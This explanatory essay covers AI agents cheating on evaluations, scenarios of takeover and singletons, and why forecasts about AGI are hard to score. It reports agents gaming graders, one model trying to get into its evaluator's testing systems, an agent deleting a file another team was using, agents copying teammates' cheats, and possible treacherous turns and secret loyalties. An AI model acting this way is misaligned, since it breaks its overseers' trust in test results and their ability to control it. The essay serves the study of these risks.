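An AI is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in its task or in the way people grade it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for such behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach a goal by a shortcut. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

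Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with model capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. In another case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

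In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for agents doing ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
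| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, which suggests that companies can greatly reduce cheating, at least of the kinds they know about.

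One of Gray Swan's scenarios closely resembles the omitted-attribute problem. An agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. It pursued the stated goal of freeing space at the expense of something else people cared about.

An agent that behaves well alone may behave worse in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six advanced models. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anybody else's work. After seeing a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. Agents that had seen a successful cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no earlier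 work to copy (70%, compared with 32% of those that hadn't).

Most reported harm outside the laboratory has been small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. It classified only 6% as reward hacking and 43% as agents doing more than the user wanted. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

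### From cheating to dystopia

According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A sufficiently capable model might get the highest score by taking control of the grading, and then of anyone who could take that control away.

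Evidence of cheating supports the first part of this reasoning by showing that developers' tests leave out things people care about and that models exploit the gaps. It also shows that a model can understand a rule and still break it. But an agent that cheats to finish a task may have no further aim once the task is over. A lasting dystopia would require an aim that persists across tasks and enough power to defeat everyone who tried to intervene.

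Current agents don't appear to have that power. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes cases of agents exceeding their authority and deceiving users, but no agent in these cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. These agents also appear to be far from able to set up copies of themselves that could survive a determined effort to shut them down. But cheating can grow into something more serious. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face grew out of their attempts to fool a test's automatic scorer.

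In terms of the earlier example, human oversight, security measures and laws limit how far an AI can reduce the values that its goal leaves out. Rival systems might strengthen or weaken those limits. The cheating rates measure how often agents push against the limits, but they are little evidence of whether the limits would hold against a superintelligence. People who think they would hold can accept every figure in Gray Swan's table and still expect no dystopia. Even 0.8% may seem too high to those who think the limits would fail, because a company that ran a million such tasks would expect about 8,000 cases of cheating.

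Lower rates are also reassuring only if the tests catch most of the cheating. Anthropic's assessment of incidents during cybersecurity tests found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models, but the company's checks before release had failed to reveal how severe the misalignment was. A fall in measured cheating from 14.1% to 4.1% could mean that a model cheated less, or that it cheated as often as before and hid 71% of the cases. The second explanation is less likely while agents leave clear traces in their logs, but it would become harder to rule out if they got better at hiding their cheating.

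The cheating rates therefore support a forecast of frequent mistakes much better than a forecast of dystopia. A model that pursued the same unwanted aim across unrelated tasks and tried to preserve it through retraining would be stronger evidence for Christiano's forecast. If cheating stayed rare when models ran projects lasting months and could not tell that anyone was checking, that would be a good reason to think him too pessimistic.

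## Whether one dominant system is worse than many

Rival companies, foreign governments and other AIs can help limit the harm a flawed AI does by opposing it. A singleton has no rivals, so a flaw in its goal could do more harm than the same flaw in one system among many. But rivalry also pushes people into things that none of them would choose alone, such as arms races. Some researchers expect humanity to lose control of its future through rivalry, even if no AI ever seizes power.

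### What a singleton could prevent, and what it would risk

Bostrom lists four kinds of trouble a good singleton could avoid. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war, and it could stop a race for space from using up the resources everybody wanted. If people set it up early enough, it could also keep one state or clique from winning a decisive advantage and taking nearly everything. Finally, it could steer evolution by changing which traits are an advantage. Whatever copies itself fastest tends to take over a population, and there is no firm reason to expect the fastest copiers to lead good lives.

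The main danger is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly run state faces pressures that a singleton would not. Other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, foreign technology may reach it, and reformers can point to a better-run neighbour. East Germany lost nearly three million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and its remaining citizens could see on West German television how their neighbours lived. Under a world government run on East German lines, people would have had nowhere to flee and no better-run country to compare with their own. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside itself to reduce this danger, but a bad one could abolish them.

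Which list matters more depends partly on whether good systems can restrain bad ones. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of having a disastrous goal. With ten systems whose flaws are independent, the chance that all ten are disastrous is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one is disastrous is 65%. Ten systems are therefore much safer than one if the good ones can restrain the bad, and much more dangerous if a single bad one can release a pandemic that the others can't stop. If companies train all ten in the same way, their flaws won't be independent, and both figures move towards 10%.

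Wu thinks many systems would be safer than one, even if none of them cared about people. One AI might block another's plan to exterminate humanity because the other AI would gain more from it. This protection is weak, since the AI with the plan could offer to share the gains.

### Where unchecked competition leads

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models the race for space that worries Bostrom. Colonists fly from star to star, and each colony grows for a time before launching more ships. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Colonists differ in what they value, and no authority can tell them how to behave.

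Suppose each flight covers ten light years. A patient colony stays at its star for 100 years, then launches a thousand seeds at half the speed of light, of which a hundred survive. Its descendants advance ten light years every 120 years. A hasty colony leaves after 40 years and launches only ten seeds at 80% of the speed of light, of which one survives. Its descendants advance ten light years every 52.5 years, so they pull ahead. If more than one seed survived on average, some colonists could accept fewer survivors in exchange for more speed and take the lead. Hanson concludes that each colony at the frontier ends up with one surviving successor on average, with enormous growth at each star and enormous losses in flight. Colonists fall behind if they would rather stay and enjoy what they have.

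This result requires many generations and no agreement between colonists. *Space races* argues that if ships can travel very long distances in one flight, settling the universe takes few generations, which may weaken the evolutionary pressure. Colonists who cared about happy lives might also keep up with everyone else by racing first and spending their resources on those lives later. Hanson (2008) himself writes that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

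Competition between societies has also corrected mistakes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that customs and ideologies that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. But competition removes only errors that weaken a society. Slavery on Caribbean sugar plantations was profitable, and competition between European empires helped to spread it. Competition has served ordinary people best when states needed them to be healthy, educated and willing to fight, and AI could end that need.

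### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep the economy and the state working for them. People have explicit influence through actions such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and they have further influence because companies and governments need them. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn money and spend it. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, and citizens can refuse to cooperate.

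If AI replaced human workers, companies and governments would have less reason to serve people. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but make fewer and fewer decisions. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

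Attempts to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but it leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample. It grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democracy was already strong, but it still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in its army.

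*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could shrink the market for what AI produces, or bring to power a government that restricts AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene, but they expect restrictions to work only for a time, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Clear warnings might also come late. In a simplified model they present, wages rise for years and then collapse before automation is complete.

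The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a similar story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). Firms adopt software that does most of a manager's job, and firms without it fall behind. Largely automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other, faster than any bank or regulator can follow. Consumers get cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

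Critch then changes the details, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate and keep up, but the ending is the same. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than one member's. Similarly, making one company's AI safe might achieve little while competition keeps pushing the rest in the same direction.

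It is less clear that this would happen if every company's AI did what its owners wanted, since the owners need oxygen too. Each company could still profit from harm that falls mostly on others. Suppose 100 companies can each gain 10 from a process that does 50 units of damage, spread evenly over the owners of all 100. A company that uses it gains 10 and loses only 0.5 from its own damage, but if all of them use it, each gains 10 and loses 50. Governments have solved problems like this before, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Critch's story therefore depends on governments failing as well. In one version they do, because countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries give way. The companies in his story also pursue opaque goals that came out of training, so competition isn't the only cause of the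 disaster.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) puts more emphasis on measurement. Trial and error can more easily teach an AI to persuade a voter, because votes are easy to count, than to help the voter work out which candidate would make society better. As AI gets stronger, the gap between what people can measure and what they want grows. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors own increasingly profitable companies and want to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only convince them that they are doing so. People notice some of these failures and choose better measures. Eventually, fixing the measures becomes too complex for them, and they hand that to AI as well. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a while.

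In Christiano's other, more violent mechanism, training may produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would score well, because doing good work is a way to gain influence, and selecting systems that seem trustworthy would teach them to seem trustworthy. They would behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack created a crisis too severe for people to recover from. A few systems would fail, their failures would disrupt others, and the influence-seekers would no longer gain anything by cooperating. Companies that were good at catching small failures might never have seen a medium-sized one to warn them. Christiano thinks this could happen inside one computer or across an economy of separate systems, so having many systems would not prevent it.

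A reader of Christiano's post argued that this kind of writing gives the false impression that no robot armies are involved. For people to lose power permanently, AI systems would have to end up controlling more military force than people could overcome. This is a fair correction to the idea of a dystopia without a takeover. Competition and bad metrics can explain how people hand over their armies and factories, but for people to be unable to take them back, the systems must also resist, or people must depend on them so heavily that switching them off would kill millions.

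### A singleton that obeys a few people

Other people might take control of an AI from whoever holds it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report for Forethought that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems wouldn't need people to cooperate.

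The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model. Later models might inherit that loyalty if AI trained them, and armed forces might then adopt those models without knowing about it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons and break into military networks. If the country they seized already had a decisive strategic advantage, they would control the world.

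Solving the technical problem of controlling AI could make a human takeover more likely, because an AI that nobody can direct is of little use to a dictator. Suppose there is a 30% chance that developers can control a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that a small group would then use it to seize power. The risk of a human takeover is 6%, and the risk of an uncontrolled superintelligence is 70%. If better research raised the chance of control to 90%, the risk of a human takeover would triple to 18%. The combined risk would still fall from 76% to 28%, so the higher takeover risk is a reason to work on preventing takeovers as well as on control.

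One safeguard is to train AI to refuse to help with a coup. This conflicts with corrigibility if the AI accepts any change its operators make, because plotters inside the company could train the refusal out. Developers would need to make the AI correctable only by several parties acting together. Davidson and his colleagues also recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

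A human coup could also lead to rule by AI. The plotters would have to give their AI systems control of weapons while removing the people who might notice the systems misbehaving. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that even a state that won the race to superintelligence might not stay stable internally.

### What would make an order permanent

Lock-in means that a set of values or a distribution of power becomes so entrenched that nobody can later change it. No government has achieved this, because rulers die, their successors want different things, new judges interpret laws differently, and foreign rivals intervene.

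AGI could remove several of these sources of change. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* describes a thought experiment in which the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton have the final say on what the American constitution means. An AI that preserved its founders' views could play a similar role indefinitely. If technology also ended ageing, people could no longer count on a dictator's death for a chance to start again. Bostrom adds that a singleton might use surveillance and mind control to prevent every internal challenge, in which case it could last forever.

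Lock-in can happen without a single dominant system. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* discusses dividing the stars among several owners, whose final shares would depend heavily on their initial ones even if they traded afterwards. It puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three, and forecasts that many of the technologies that make lock-in possible will follow each other quickly. People might then have only a brief chance to influence arrangements that would last a very long time.

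Hanson doubts that any of this would be permanent. He argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That is a good objection to the claim that a dystopia could last forever, but one that lasted a million years would still outlive everyone who had hoped to reform it. He also questions the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal for a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. MacAskill proposes this because he thinks the cultures best at entrenching themselves will otherwise win. But a power that could hold back every such culture might entrench itself instead.

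### Noticing and correcting errors

The table compares three possible orders by what happens after something goes wrong.

| | One AI that nobody controls | Many competing systems | One AI that obeys a few people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would people notice an error? | Perhaps, unless the AI hid it | Often, if rivals gained by exposing it | Yes, but they might be afraid to say so |
| Could anyone correct it? | Only if the AI chose to | Yes, though whoever acted alone might fall behind | Yes, while the AI stayed obedient |
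| Who could correct it? | The AI | Each owner for its own system, and governments together for shared problems | The rulers and their successors |

Having many systems helps most clearly with noticing errors, but only if the systems make different ones. Five independent reviewers who each miss a dangerous plan 20% of the time would all miss it about once in 3,000 cases, whereas five identical copies of one model would all miss it 20% of the time. The Gradient Institute warns that such shared failures can look like genuine agreement, because every system confidently reaches the same conclusion and none raises an alarm. Models from different companies fall somewhere between independent reviewers and identical copies, since they learn from much of the same text. People may also be unable to judge for themselves whether the systems are right. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*,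 Christiano said that the most likely dangers arise in a world where very few people understand the most important fields.

It is harder to compare how easily errors could be corrected. With many systems, one company's faulty product is easy to fix because customers can switch to another. But an error that all the competitors profit from may be harder to fix than it would be under a single dominant system run by people. Its rulers could order the error fixed, though they would have little reason to if it harmed only their subjects. If the dominant system were an AI that no one controlled, correction would depend on whether its goal included listening to people.

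A singleton could also be democratic. Journalists could expose its errors and voters could replace its leaders. It could still prevent arms races and stop companies from harming the public for profit. But to remain a singleton, it would need the power to stop any region from breaking away. If elections later became a sham, people who objected would have no other country to flee to.

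## Why these forecasts are hard to score

Forecasts about whether AGI will lead to a singleton, and whether anyone will control it, are hard to score because each question has only one answer, which may take decades to arrive. People who disagree could state probabilities now and compare them with the results later, as weather forecasters do, but this works when there are many forecasts and the answers come soon.

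### The Brier score

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once people know the outcome. The most common one, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, is:

(p − o)<sup>2</sup>

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

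Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 80%, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 100% gives 0.20, which is worse because lower scores are better.

A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The worse forecaster will score better 30% of the time, when the event doesn't happen. The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per question, so they need about 230 independent questions to have a 95% chance of being ahead. Rare events are even harder to score, because a forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 0.01% does only about one ten-thousandth of a point worse per question, on average, than one who gives the true chance.

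Scoring forecasts can be very informative when there are enough outcomes to compare them with. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically off in some very important areas.

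### Kurzweil's record

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made an unusually large number of checkable predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009 in detail. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers grade 172 statements from the book on a five-point scale from true to false. The volunteers chose true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments. The researchers considered this surprisingly good for ten-year forecasts, but found that Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate.

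The same book's predictions for 2019 did worse. According to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), graders rated 12% of them true, 12% weakly true and 50% false. One reader's forecast of these results, made by lowering the 2009 figures, was still too optimistic.

The grades depend partly on how graders treat predictions with several parts. If a prediction has five parts and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%. A grader who requires every part to be right will therefore give a much lower mark than one who accepts "mostly right". The nine *Assessing Kurzweil* volunteers reduced this problem by grading separate statements instead of whole passages. They still couldn't calculate a Brier score, because Kurzweil hadn't given probabilities.

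Many futurists are harder to grade than Kurzweil, because a useful test needs many clear predictions whose dates have passed. The programmer Dan Luu tried to score several and found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague, most of Jacque Fresco's too far in the future, and Buckminster Fuller's too few.

### One event with disputed terms

Forecasts about a singleton fail on all of these counts. If AGI did produce one, a forecaster who had given it a 90% chance would score 0.01, and one who had given it 10% would score 0.81. That single outcome would be reasonable evidence for one extreme view over the other, but it would barely separate a forecaster who said 30% from one who said 50%.

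People might disagree about whether a singleton had emerged. If the United States and China enforced a treaty that prevented anyone else from building superintelligence, some judges would see a singleton and others would see two great powers with a common policy. Precise criteria for answering the question yes or no would make the forecasts possible to score, but could miss what people cared about.

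The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, ran into this problem with *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released. Forecasters who had correctly expected a government to intervene soon got no credit.

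Another option is to let a panel decide whether AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of whether more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that it does. The definition requires an AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which readers can easily miss if a headline gives only the date.

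A forecast of how a panel will vote can differ from a forecast of the event itself. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The comments under its *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected the wording after readers objected. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to report it if it happens and 20% to report it if it doesn't. Their best answer to the question is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%, which is higher than the 20% chance they give the event.

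### No deadline, and perhaps no judges

Bostrom hypothesizes that a singleton will eventually form. This could be confirmed if one forms, but it can't be refuted by the world still having many powers on any given date. The claim that people will keep control of superintelligence has the opposite problem, because a loss of control would refute it and no number of safe years would confirm it. Adding a deadline makes either claim possible to score but also changes it. If no singleton exists in 2050, for example, a forecast of one in 2100 could still be right.

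If the outcome is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and this distorts forecasters' incentives. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of p can be scored only if people survive, and their Brier score is then p<sup>2</sup>. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should answer 0%, even if they think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. In late 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 1.8% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. That figure may reflect what they believed, but the scoring gave them no reason to report their beliefs honestly.

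### When the condition never comes true

Many of the most useful forecasts are conditional, such as forecasts of what would happen if a singleton formed or if one company got far ahead. If a singleton has a 30% chance of forming, a forecast of what would follow has a 70% chance of never being scored. If the forecast also assumes that the singleton has escaped human control, and a singleton has a 50% chance of doing so, the chance that it is never scored rises to 85%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says one reason prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions is that they have to refund all the bets when the condition isn't met.

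Some forecasts also depend on a condition with no fixed date. Metaculus is due to settle *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024) on 1 January 2036, but if AGI arrived in 2032, the site would have to wait until 2037.

Conditional questions are still popular because they separate disagreements about the pace of AI from disagreements about its effects. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) how several hypothetical conditions would change AI progress and its effects on society. The institute's 2026 panel also made conditional forecasts about catastrophes in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity. The median expert gave such a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.08% chance if AI progress was slow and a 1% chance if it was rapid. At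 most one of these two forecasts can be scored, because progress can't be both slow and rapid.

Even a correct conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what. Forecasters might think a catastrophe more likely if one company were two years ahead of the rest, but only because very rapid progress would produce both the lead and the catastrophe. In that case, breaking up the company might not make anyone safer. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to measure its effects. This may show how good a forecaster is at causal questions in general, though the forecaster could be much worse at them outside the game.

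### Good behaviour and the prediction horizon

People may be unable to judge the forecasts early by watching how AI behaves on the way to superintelligence. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, explains why with a comparison to sceptical theists, philosophers of religion who defend belief in God against the argument that the world contains pointless suffering. They reply that God knows far more than people do, so suffering that seems pointless to us may not be. Danaher finds the same pattern in Bostrom's warning about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. If an AI is much cleverer than the people testing it, they can't infer from its good behaviour that it is safe.

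The better an AI can hide its aims, the less a passed test shows that it is safe. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a system has dangerous aims, and a safe system passes their test 99% of the time. If a dangerous system passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 2.5%. If a dangerous system passes 80% of the time, the chance falls only to about 17%. If a dangerous system can imitate a safe one perfectly, the chance stays at 20% however many tests the system passes.

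Danaher thinks this reasoning has serious consequences. In a summary for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he compares them with a problem that critics find in sceptical theism, which is that people who distrust such inferences may end up unable to trust much of what they observe. He suggests that the parallel could either refute the pessimists or be another reason to agree with them. The strict version, in which good behaviour is no evidence at all, seems too strong for systems that exist now. Testers have caught current models cheating and deceiving, so these models can't yet hide all their bad behaviour. But a forecast that an AI will turn on people only once it is strong enough predicts the same observations, up to that point, as a forecast that it never will, so scoring can't distinguish the two in time to help.

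A more general doubt is whether anyone can forecast events beyond superintelligence at all. In a 1993 essay, copied as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". In 1997, a member of the Extropians list adopted Vinge's definition of the singularity as the point beyond which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied that such a point depends on who is predicting and when. If he found a way to make even one meaningful prediction about intelligence after that point, he wrote, there would be no singularity for him, however fast everything else changed.

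Bostrom is right that some things beyond the horizon may still be predictable. A beginner playing a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win. Predicting whether a singleton forms may be more like predicting the winner, because it concerns the broad result. But chess has fixed rules and a long record of champions beating beginners, and there is no such record for superintelligence.

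### What experts have said

Very few surveys have asked whether AGI would produce one dominant system. Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, an undated article by a research company, reports interviews with 32 researchers. About 58% expected many separate AIs, 21% expected AI to unite into one system, and 21% said neither or both. The most common reason for expecting many was competition between companies and countries. Hanson, who took part, said coordination is very hard, while Yampolskiy expected the best algorithms and shared data to produce a unified superintelligence.

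These figures are weak evidence. Only about 24 of the 32 people seem to have given answers that Emerj could count, because 14 out of 24 is 58% and 5 out of 24 is 21%, while no whole number out of 32 gives 58%. Even if those 24 were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share who expected many AIs could be anywhere from about 39% to 76%. The question was also loose. It asked whether AI would "unite or fragment", and some people chose fragmentation because they expected only specialised programs, such as one that picks racehorses, rather than a balance of power between superintelligences.

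Larger surveys cover harm instead. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The paper on that survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion as examples of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute also asks four leading AI models for forecasts, which it published in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

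| Forecasters | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's experts | A catastrophe such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for each of 18 risks | Five years | At least 10% |
| Institute's experts | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| Institute's experts | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2050 | 2% |
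| Institute's experts, if AI progress is rapid | The same | By 2050 | 5% |
| Four AI models | A similar catastrophe | By 2050 | 6% |

The definition of a catastrophe explains most of the range, but the first two rows are difficult to reconcile. The institute's experts thought that if a harmful event happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance of any such event by then. MIT's experts gave nearly as high a chance to each of 18 separate risks, although the example of harm in their survey involved many more deaths. They may have been adding up harm across a whole kind of risk instead of imagining a single event. Even so, the two surveys could give a reader very different impressions of expert opinion. Neither headline result covers how many powerful systems there would be or whether people could correct them.

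In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. They remained far apart on whether AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster gave this about a 2% chance, and the median AI expert 12%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions resolved by mid-2025, so their records gave no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecast. If no such catastrophe happens by 2100, the two forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.0004 and 0.014 (lower is better), but a reader who had trusted both groups equally should then trust the superforecasters only slightly more.

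### When expert judgement fails

Armstrong and colleagues argue that experts' performance depends more on the type of task than on their skill. Drawing on work by the psychologist James Shanteau, they explain that experts do well on repeated tasks that give quick feedback and can be divided into parts, but badly on unique problems, predictions about behaviour, and tasks without feedback. Forecasting AGI has nearly all of the unfavourable features.

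In a collection of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 gave a timeline. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 years for non-experts'. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Credentials were also a poor guide to accuracy. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, had excellent qualifications but badly underestimated the problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in computing, but in 1965 he correctly predicted that the optimism would fade.

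Armstrong and colleagues add that hard work is easier to forecast than insight. Project managers can often estimate how long a bridge will take, but nobody could reliably predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize Problems. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. In 2025, the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. OpenAI published an AI solution to another of the problems that September, so the 5% forecast scores 0.90, close to the worst possible mark.

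Other recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. In spring 2026 the institute's experts predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

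AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes the optimists look less accurate. By August 2026, the site had settled five of the twelve prominent predictions it tracks and marked four as misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the site selects the most prominent predictions and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. Todd estimates that developments the company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

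Forecasters who have predicted AI capabilities well may not be as good at predicting who will hold power. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, and finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, including that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents. Its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. Whether one project could dominate the world is largely a question of this second kind, because it depends on governments, armies and alliances at least as much as on software.

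### Grading forecasters against each other

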